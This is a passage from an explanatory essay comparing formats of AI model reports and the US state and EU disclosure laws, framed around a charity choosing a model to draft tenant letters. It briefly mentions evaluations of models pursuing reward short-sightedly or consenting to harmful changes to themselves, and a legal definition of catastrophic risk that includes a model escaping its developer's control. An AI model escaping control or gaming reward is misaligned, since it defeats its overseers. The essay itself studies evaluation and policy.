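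GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013 in the last column, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 was especially misleading. With such a high α, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. By a rough calculation, they would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model had produced them. The clearer result is that people's expectations were poor for all eight models when mistakes were penalized heavily.

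The researchers also used their small language model to predict from the survey what people would expect of these eight models, rather than asking people directly. Survey participants saw only one answer and didn't know which model had written it, whereas someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years may have learned where it fails. The eight models are also old, and the leading models of late 2026 would get many of these questions right. But an error is more dangerous when nobody expects it, and people who use a model that rarely makes mistakes have few chances to learn where it makes them.

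People who read test scores face the same problem as the survey participants, because they know a model succeeded on certain questions and have to guess what else it can do. A score is weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than it would be about a person's. A person who passed a law exam could probably get a notice period right, so the charity manager might naturally, and perhaps correctly, expect the same of a model that did very well on the exam.

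An accurate report of a failure can also cause under-reliance, where people trust a model less than they should. If a model gets an easy question wrong, people tend to assume that it will fail on harder ones too. The manager might read that a model miscounts the words in a paragraph and reject it for drafting letters, even though it may draft them well.

Developers could use Vafa and colleagues' method to deal with both problems. They could show people a model's published scores, ask what they expect of the model, and find the tasks on which those expectations are most often wrong. Listing these tasks beside the scores in the report would correct the mistakes readers are likely to make.

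## Which forms of report help more than a fixed document?

Nobody can foresee every use of a language model, so even a developer who lists the tasks on which readers tend to misjudge a model has to guess what those readers want it for. The 2023 research roadmap gives this as a reason to let people try a model on their own inputs as well as read about it. The charity manager, for example, could paste in an old letter from a Polish-speaking tenant and see what the model drafts.

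Other researchers have kept the written report but tried to make it shorter, more specific or easier to compare. These goals can conflict. For example, a trial on the manager's own letters gives the most relevant evidence possible, but it provides no evidence about other models until the manager repeats it with them.

### Cards that readers can try out

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) designed a model card for analysts who use language technology at work without formal training in it. They started from a real Hugging Face card for a small model that labels sentences as positive or negative.

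The first interviews were with ten experts, mostly in AI ethics and language technology. All ten doubted that an untrained analyst would understand the standard model card or know how to act on it, and all found it too wordy to skim. Most liked the layout of a mocked-up interactive version. One expert, however, insisted that cards should stay standardised and wanted them to clearly separate, visually, the developer's facts from what readers found by experimenting.

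The working prototype separated a short, plain-language overview, with technical details a click away, from a chart of the model's performance. Analysts could explore the chart by typing in sentences, uploading a dataset or selecting a subgroup of the existing data. If they disagreed with the model's label for a sentence they had typed, they could contest it, and the chart then treated their label as the right answer. The prototype also displayed a warning when a subgroup was very small. One of the experts had briefly been impressed by a good score before noticing how few sentences it covered.

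Twenty analysts then tried both cards. After exploring the standard card, almost half couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it classified text in some general way, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three others got it right but weren't confident. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

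These results probably make the interactive card look better than it is. Everyone saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when someone guided them through the interactive one. The new card also had simpler wording, a better layout and more warnings. Participants said they would prefer it even without the interactive features, so a developer could get some of the benefit by rewriting the fixed document. None of the analysts had formal training, but Crisan and colleagues list 11 of them as having advanced or expert skills in machine learning or data science, so the charity manager might find either card harder to use than they did.

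The new card left some things unclear. One analyst agreed that unintended uses were important but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" The prototype offered ready-made sentences for checking how the model treated sensitive groups, but analysts mostly preferred their own examples, and only four thought the ready-made ones could stimulate discussion. People who question a model themselves tend to test for problems they have already thought of, which is a general weakness of this approach. Two analysts also worried that more guidance on ethics and safety could create a false sense of security.

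Another analyst imagined opening six or seven cards at once, mainly to rule models out. A quick trial seems useful for the same purpose. The manager may reasonably drop a model immediately if it badly garbles a typical letter, but one good draft is little reason to adopt it.

### What designers learned from examples

The roadmap's argument comes partly from *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam et al., 2023), an earlier study by the same researchers and two colleagues. They gave 23 software product designers, most of them at one large technology company, a realistic scenario in which users of a social media site were sharing articles without understanding them. The designers had about 25 minutes to design a feature using a model the site's company already had access to, which summarised a text by extracting three sentences from it. They were given the model's documentation, adapted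 from Microsoft's, and a spreadsheet of 20 articles with the model's summary of each.

The documentation was useful. Its examples of intended uses gave several participants their first ideas. Nine participants made their design depend on the type of article or the quality of the summary, for instance by summarising only longer articles. After their first attempt, participants received a list of harms that summarisation models can cause, and some then argued against using the model at all. This is some of the best evidence that written warnings can affect what people plan to do with a model. But the study had no comparison group without the documents, and no agreed right answer for judging the designs.

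Only five of the 23 said they understood the model well. They had little trouble following the text but struggled to work out what it meant for their own users. The limitations section, for example, focused on standard performance measures, while a designer might also need to know whether a summary would be too long for the screen. Their questions also changed as their designs did, and a fixed document can't change with them.

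The 20 examples helped participants imagine how users would react to the summaries, but they also led to some shaky conclusions. One participant decided not to summarise opinion pieces based on a few of the model's outputs. Eight participants looked through different kinds of examples for factors that made the summaries worse, but Liao and colleagues warn that conclusions reached this way may be inaccurate.

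Six participants had little experience of designing with AI. Five of them skipped looking at several examples, compared with two of the other 17. Yet three of the six felt they understood the model well, compared with two of the 17. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the people who most need a trial may be the least likely to run one properly, and may feel confident anyway. If so, adding a "try the model" box isn't enough. Liao and colleagues recommend helping people build a set of examples that represents their own use, including unusual cases, and telling them how common each behaviour is.

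### How much a few good answers prove

Suppose the manager tries ten letters and all ten drafts are right. If a model makes a mistake in a proportion *p* of letters, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* letters is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that gets one letter in ten wrong would therefore pass this trial about 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, the manager would need 59 correct drafts in a row, or 299 for an error rate below 1%.

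The manager also shouldn't demand a perfect run, because a model with a 2% error rate would get through 59 letters without an error only 30% of the time. The manager should instead count the errors and check what kind they are. The formula assumes that the letters are a random sample and that somebody notices every error. If the manager picks ten simple letters and can't read Polish, ten apparent successes are weaker evidence still.

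### Summaries written by another model

A reader who wants more than a score but can't read thousands of answers could have a language model summarise them. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Report Cards*. It turns a set of questions on one topic, and a model's answers to them, into about ten short entries in prose. According to the physics card for Llama 3 70B, for instance, the model has a solid grasp of Newton's laws but misunderstands the third law when it has to identify pairs of forces.

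The evaluator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a few answers at a time and drafts a summary. It then adds the summary to the existing card, or merges the two if the result would be too long. Cards made from all the answers at once tended to be too general.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the cards were specific, faithful and easy to interpret. To test specificity, they gave another language model two report cards and two models' answers to the same three questions, and asked it to match the answers to the cards. Random guessing would succeed half the time. They compared the cards with a few sample answers from each model, and with a simple rule that matched the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score.

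| Topic | Report cards | Sample answers | Overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Consenting to harmful changes to itself | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Short-sighted pursuit of reward | 80% | 95% | 60% |

Across the seven academic subjects in the test, the cards did at most three percentage points better than the rule based on overall scores, so their ten entries of prose were hardly more useful for telling models apart than knowing which model was better overall. The cards helped much more on the last two topics, which concern a model's behaviour. Sample answers did even better there, but largely because each model has characteristic phrases. When the researchers cut the sample answers down to the models' final choices, the cards did best.

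In the faithfulness test, a language model read pairs of cards and picked the more capable model in each pair. The resulting ranking matched the models' real performance more closely than rankings based on sample answers or on public votes from a general leaderboard. In the interpretability test, 18 volunteers who knew the subjects gave 230 sets of ratings, each time seeing a question, the model's answer and an extract from the card. Average ratings for clarity, relevance and informativeness were all above 4 out of 5.

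In the tests that resembled a decision, language models read the cards. People only gave their opinions, and none of them had to use a card to predict where a model would fail.

The method could still suit the charity, because the input could be the model's drafts of the charity's own letters. But the evaluator would have to recognise a wrong notice period, so someone who knows tenancy law should supply the right answers. A prose card also lacks the numbers that ability profiles provide. An entry such as "struggles with scanned dates" would help the property firm decide where to look, but the firm couldn't tell whether the error rate was above 5%, the level at which checking becomes worthwhile.

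### What a reader needs to know about a test

A test result can mislead if the reader doesn't know who ran the test or under what conditions. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (*Audit Cards*, 2025) drew on 25 earlier papers to list what should be reported with a test result. They want testers to cover six subjects, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. They then scored 20 reports on leading models, from both developers and outside testers, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for full coverage.

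| Subject | A question it could answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Do the testers know this field? | 0.75 |
| What they tested | Was it the model alone or a finished product? | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | What does a score of 80% mean in practice? | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Were the safeguards switched on? | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the testers, and who paid them? | 0.15 |
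| Review | Did anyone independent check the work? | 1.10 |

An audit card might have settled part of the dispute over the chatbots that gave wrong voting information, by recording which interface produced each answer. Staufer and colleagues also want testers to say what would make a result obsolete, such as a lot of further fine-tuning. A charity planning to use a model for two years would want to know this, but none of the 20 reports included it.

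The scores measure how thoroughly testers reported, not how well they tested. A report could earn full marks for review by stating that no review took place and explaining why. The card also can't stop testers from making false statements, and filling it in takes time that small organisations may not have. Staufer and colleagues suggest that testers could add the information to existing system cards, which would avoid another document but lengthen cards that readers already struggle to finish.

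The researchers also interviewed ten experts on evaluation. Some said that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers have little time or technical knowledge. The interviews helped refine the format, but they don't show whether audit cards help people read test results more accurately.

### Putting scores in a shared format

Context is most useful when different testers record it in the same way. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard format for test results and a public database to hold them. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scoring method. It can also include individual questions and answers. Software converts results from several common testing programs into this format.

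One example of the problem is LLaMA 65B, an older model with two published scores on the same benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8, from testers who used different software. The database keeps both scores and shows the difference in method.

Even a measure with a single name can hide two calculations. Researchers often use perplexity, where lower is better, to see whether shrinking a model has made it worse at predicting text. If *L* is the model's total prediction error on a text and *N* is the text's length, perplexity is

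e^(*L*/*N*)

Some programs count *N* in tokens and others in words. For Llama 2 7B, counting tokens gives about 5.5 and counting words gives about 8.8, from the same predictions. A buyer who compared one model's token figure with another's word figure could easily choose the worse model.

The database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but the platform that ran the model is missing or unknown for 98% of results. Batzner and colleagues also found that five companies made 23 of the 24 AI systems that people test most often, so a buyer considering a less famous model will probably find fewer results.

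*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) turns such records into readable pages. Someone who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can trace the number to a particular version of the test, the part of the test it covers, the scoring rule and the organisation that reported it. The page also flags missing settings and conflicting results, and it has separate views for researchers and people in policy.

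Applying this to about 102,000 results showed that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Those cases may not be typical, since popular models and benchmarks attract more testers. Still, the charity manager should treat a small lead in a table of scores as a tie unless the testers clearly used the same method.

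Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people in technical and policy jobs about what they needed from reports and what got in their way. As with audit cards, the interviews are evidence of what experts want. The cards should make it easier to notice when two scores aren't comparable, but they don't help anyone test a model on eviction letters.

### A system card the size of a trading card

Campsie and colleagues took the opposite approach to audit cards and tried to fit the most useful parts of each system card they had collected onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The Free Systems website now has 28 of these, covering models from nine companies, and lets visitors compare them.

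The card for GPT-6 Astra gives the model a capability score of 99, labels it strong in reasoning, mathematics and working as an agent, and lists results such as 99.9 on a test of learning unfamiliar games. According to a short description on the card, Astra leaves substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. This would be more useful to the manager than anything else on the card, and few people would have found it in OpenAI's 28,000-word report.

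The score of 99 is more worrying because it looks like an exam mark, and a hurried reader could take it to mean that the model is right 99% of the time. Campsie and colleagues know how hard the scores are to compare, but a trading card has little room for caveats. They describe the project as an experiment in whether the material would fit, which is a different question from whether people who read the cards choose better models.

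Someone who wants a short answer could also give the full system card to a chatbot and ask about their own task. This takes little effort, and the answer can be tailored to the work of a lawyer or a caseworker. But the chatbot can't provide evidence that the card doesn't contain. If the manager asks how often a model gets notice periods wrong in Polish, the chatbot should say that the card doesn't cover this, because a plausible guess would be worse than no answer. The manager should at least ask which page the answer comes from and check it.

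### Choosing between the formats

The table compares the formats for someone with a particular task in mind. The judgements are rough and depend on how well each format is carried out.

| Format | Fit to the reader's task | Effort | Comparing models | Main source of false confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive card | High with the reader's own cases | High for the developer, moderate for the reader | Poor, unless the reader tries the same cases on each model | A few lucky successes |
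| Report card in prose | High with the reader's own cases, otherwise low | Low to read, higher if the reader supplies cases | Fair | Fluent descriptions without error rates |
| Audit card | Low | High for the tester | Good for spotting differences in method | A thorough account of a poor test |
| Structured record | Low | Low once the software exists | Best | Neat pages that rest on incomplete data |
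| Trading card | Low | Very low for the reader | Quick but crude | One impressive number |

Most of the evidence for these formats comes from people's opinions. Crisan and colleagues also checked whether analysts could say what the model did, but this mainly revealed failings in the standard card. Liao and colleagues came closest to studying decisions, because their participants had to design something, but the researchers couldn't tell whose decisions were right. None of these studies measured whether a format led people to pick a better model or accept fewer wrong outputs.

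Until someone does, the best reason to prefer one format is that it supplies information the reader lacks. The charity manager lacks evidence about letters to Polish-speaking tenants, so the trial matters most. DocML and similar tools help developers write better cards, but only the charity has the letters needed for this trial. A trading card or a structured record could help the manager narrow the choice to two or three models, and the limitations section of each system card could suggest what to include in the trial. The manager could then give every model the same 60 letters, chosen at random from last year's post, and ask a Polish-speaking caseworker to mark the drafts without knowing which model wrote them.

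## Can reports protect users who never read them?

The tenants who receive the charity's letters won't take part in that trial, and most will never know which model drafted the letters. A report could still protect them, much as food inspectors protect us, if someone else reads it and then changes the product, refuses to buy it or warns other people.

A report can protect users who never read it only if the developer reports the problem, a reader notices it, someone with the power to act hears about it, and the fix reaches the product that generates the tenant's letter. As an illustration, if each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 24% of problems would get fixed.

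### Readers who act for other people

All four steps worked in June 2026. AI researchers who had read the Claude Fable 5 card protested, and this led Anthropic to stop hiding one of the model's safeguards, which benefited engineers who had never opened the card.

The conditions were unusually good, because the hidden safeguard affected the kind of people who read system cards. If each of *n* readers independently has a chance *q* of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one of them notices is

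1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 200 interested readers each have a 2% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 98%. With five readers, it is about 10%. A card probably has far more readers who know about AI research than about tenancy law, so a sentence that should worry a housing lawyer could easily go unnoticed.

Downstream developers can pass on a warning, as ROOST did in November 2026 when it told platforms about the precision caveat in OpenAI's card for its child sexual abuse classifier. This does not show that any platform then changed its plans.

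It's harder to find a buyer who refused a model because of its report. When the US government decided to repeal its model card requirement for health software, it knew of no public evidence that a hospital had done so. The software engineering researchers who left out two models because of an earlier study came closer, but they had an independent test of exactly the job they cared about. Few buyers will find such a test in a developer's report.

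Outside evaluators can read the cards for buyers, but they may distort what they pass on. A buyer who saw only the summary of Simula's findings, without the test conditions behind the most alarming figure, might have rejected Anthropic's model for a bad reason.

Regulators can also demand information that a company hasn't published. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.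 The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and came a few weeks after cybersecurity incidents at several large AI labs.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The timing suggests that the incidents prompted these questions more than anything in a system card did. The Commission is unlikely to hear about a wrong deadline in one tenant's letter.

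### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws about model reports. California's came first, in September 2025, and has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed its law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026.

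All three apply to "frontier developers", who have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer that releases a new model, or a substantially modified one, must publish a transparency report containing:

- its website address and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
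- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same list. In all three states, a developer can comply by putting the information in a system card or model card.

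Developers therefore have to state intended uses, but the laws set no standard for how specific those statements must be. "Writing and analysis" would probably be enough. The charity manager could learn whether a developer claims to support Polish, but not how well the model writes it. None of the three laws requires developers to disclose known weaknesses, or test results for ordinary tasks.

The laws require much more disclosure about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of this risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack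 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Routine errors, such as wrong dates in eviction letters, could be widespread without meeting this definition.

That isn't a flaw in the laws, because legislators wrote them mainly to deal with disasters. Tenants have as much to lose from a disaster as anyone, and nobody expects them to assess a model's knowledge of biology. The indirect route probably works best here, because governments and safety researchers have the expertise and a reason to read the reports.

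The bans on false statements also focus on catastrophic risk. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about that risk or how it manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A false score for legal writing falls outside these bans, but other laws may cover it, since California and New York leave duties under other laws in place.

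California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the attorney general brings the case, so a tenant can't use either law to sue over a missing or misleading report. Neither state's penalty section covers smaller frontier developers, even though they must also publish the basic list.

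Illinois goes furthest because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

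These are sensible safeguards, but the audit covers only compliance with the law. An auditor would check that a company had listed its model's intended uses, but wouldn't have to check whether the model performed them well. Illinois also wants machine-readable summaries so that people can verify developers' claims more easily, but only for the summaries about catastrophic risk.

The laws also don't cover many products and models. New York's law applies to frontier developers that make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a software firm that only builds a tenant-advice tool on another company's model has nothing to report. OpenAI voluntarily published its card for the abuse classifier, one of the most useful recent cards. None of the three laws would have required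 it, because a narrow image classifier isn't a general-purpose model.

### What the European Union requires

The EU focuses more on firms that build on other companies' models. Article 53 of its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give these firms enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This is close to what Liao and Wortman Vaughan call functional understanding.

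The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, are much more limited. They include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, technical facts such as its size and input format, and information about its data, but not test results. Developers must keep a record of test results for the AI Office and national authorities, who can ask to see it. The public is entitled to a summary of the training content.

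A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Companies that sign the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) can record the information on a standard form, but they need only consider whether to publish any of it. The European Commission explains that a separate chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

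The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who should receive each item. It recommends about 200 words on intended uses, but a developer may describe restricted or prohibited uses instead, so a company could complete this part without saying what its model is good for. The form also has a space for the main characteristics of the data, including its languages, but that answer goes only to the authorities. The firm building the charity's tool wouldn't automatically learn anything about the amount of Polish in the training data.

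However, the firm can ask the developer for information. Companies that sign the code promise to answer downstream firms' requests for what they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. This could be the most useful disclosure duty for the charity, because the firm could ask about errors in Polish legal dates before building anything. But the developer can protect trade secrets and may have no figure to give, and the promise doesn't mention running new tests.

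A charity that only pastes letters into a chatbot probably can't use this route, because it isn't building an AI system. Developers of free, open models don't have to inform downstream firms unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's current text of Article 53 has no passages marked as amended. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the main effect is to give businesses more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Those requirements include giving information to the organisations that use such a system. These organisations are closer to the public, and the duty to inform them will now start later.

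The table compares the main duties by how far they would help someone judge a model for a particular task.

| Information | Required by | Who receives it | Use in judging a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, restrictions and languages | California, New York, Illinois | The public | Some: can rule a model out |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | California, New York, Illinois | The public | Almost none for ordinary work |
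| Audit of compliance with the law | Illinois | The public, with redactions | Almost none |
| Capabilities and limitations | EU | Firms that build on the model | Potentially high, if they ask specific questions |
| Test results | EU | Authorities, on request | Potentially high, but buyers may never see them |
| Summary of training content | EU | The public | A little |

### Does disclosure shift the blame?

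Some critics think disclosure can make matters worse for users. The roadmap draws on a well-known version of this argument, "Seeing without knowing" (2018), in which Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing how a system works doesn't by itself enable anyone to hold its makers to account. Transparency can put the burden on individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what to do. If they have no power over the system, knowing about its faults may change nothing.

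A tenant can still bear the loss from an error even when everyone involved has disclosed something. Suppose one of the charity's letters gives the wrong deadline and the tenant loses their home. The developer can point to the part of its system card about uneven performance across languages, the software firm can point to the developer's card, and the charity can point to a line at the foot of the letter advising tenants to seek legal help.

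Disclosure can also give people a false sense of control. A manager who has read about attacks that use hidden instructions may feel that the charity has dealt with them, though the manager can't change the model's safeguards and may have no better model to switch to.

Expecting every user to read the report also wastes time. If 1,000 housing charities each spent two hours reading a system card, that would total 2,000 hours, and probably none of them would learn how often the model gets notice periods wrong. One tenants' organisation could test this in perhaps 50 hours and publish the results for everyone.

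The US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) accepted part of this criticism. Its *AI System Disclosures* (2024) compares inconsistent model documents to dense privacy notices, which put "a heavy burden on consumers and users". It also quotes researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who thought long model cards and system cards were important but "not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities".

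Supporters of disclosure reply that people can check a public statement and hold whoever made it accountable. In a press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the state's law, said the law "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". Mozilla made a similar point to NTIA when it described model cards as a starting point for regulators' investigations. NTIA itself noticed that Meta had broken down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, but described LLaMA 2's data only as a new mix from public sources.

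This is a good reply, since it doesn't depend on users reading anything. Simula's criticism of Anthropic, for example, relied on Anthropic's own figures. Publishing a weakness can also make it harder for a developer to avoid blame, because it proves that the company knew. Liability law largely determines whether a warning excuses the developer or becomes evidence against it, and these disclosure laws mostly leave liability law unchanged. New York's law explicitly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident.

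But people can only check a statement if it is specific. Nobody could prove that a model isn't "intended for business writing". A developer that claimed its model got the notice period right in 98% of 500 Polish letters would risk being proved wrong, because an outsider could repeat the test. Developers therefore have a reason to stay vague about ordinary tasks, and the state laws let them. Legislators could require at least one test result for each intended use. Developers might respond by listing fewer and broader uses, but even one relevant score would give outsiders something to check.

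The critics are right that disclosure alone protects people poorly, especially those who can't choose another product. That is a reason to add other safeguards, such as requiring a person to check legal deadlines, but a weak reason to let developers publish less. If they published less, tenants would still bear the losses, and the people trying to help tenants would know less.

### Starting from the reader

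If different readers protect the public in different ways, one long report may serve most of them badly. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should first decide who a report is for and what decision it should inform. The article promotes draft disclosure recommendations from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that employs Wallace and is one of Allison-Hope's consulting clients.

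One proposal borrows the idea of materiality from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. Benchmark scores, for example, may be material to a customer but probably mean little to an investor or a policymaker. Under the proposal, companies would also report on a regular schedule, with consistent methods and in formats that readers can compare.

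Anthropic wrote its September 2026 report on misuse of its models for governments, cybersecurity teams and other AI developers. One case concerned a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The people who use those SIM cards are unlikely to read the report, but it could help them if its intended readers use it to disrupt similar systems.

Materiality would also improve reports on ordinary tasks. The property firm's decision depended on whether the error rate was above 5%, so the separate score for scanned pages was material, unlike most of the other scores. A developer can't know every customer's threshold, but it could publish results for common kinds of input and let customers calculate the error rate for their own mix.

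The proposal is based on its authors' experience of corporate sustainability reporting and includes no test of whether AI reports written this way lead to better decisions. Much of their work concerns investors, who may care about a faulty model only once it threatens the company's profits. A company that chose investors as its audience could follow the advice fully and still tell the charity nothing useful. Somebody therefore has to make sure that companies also write for people with less money and influence. For the tenant, the material facts would fit on the letter itself: that a language model drafted it, and what number to call to have the deadline checked.
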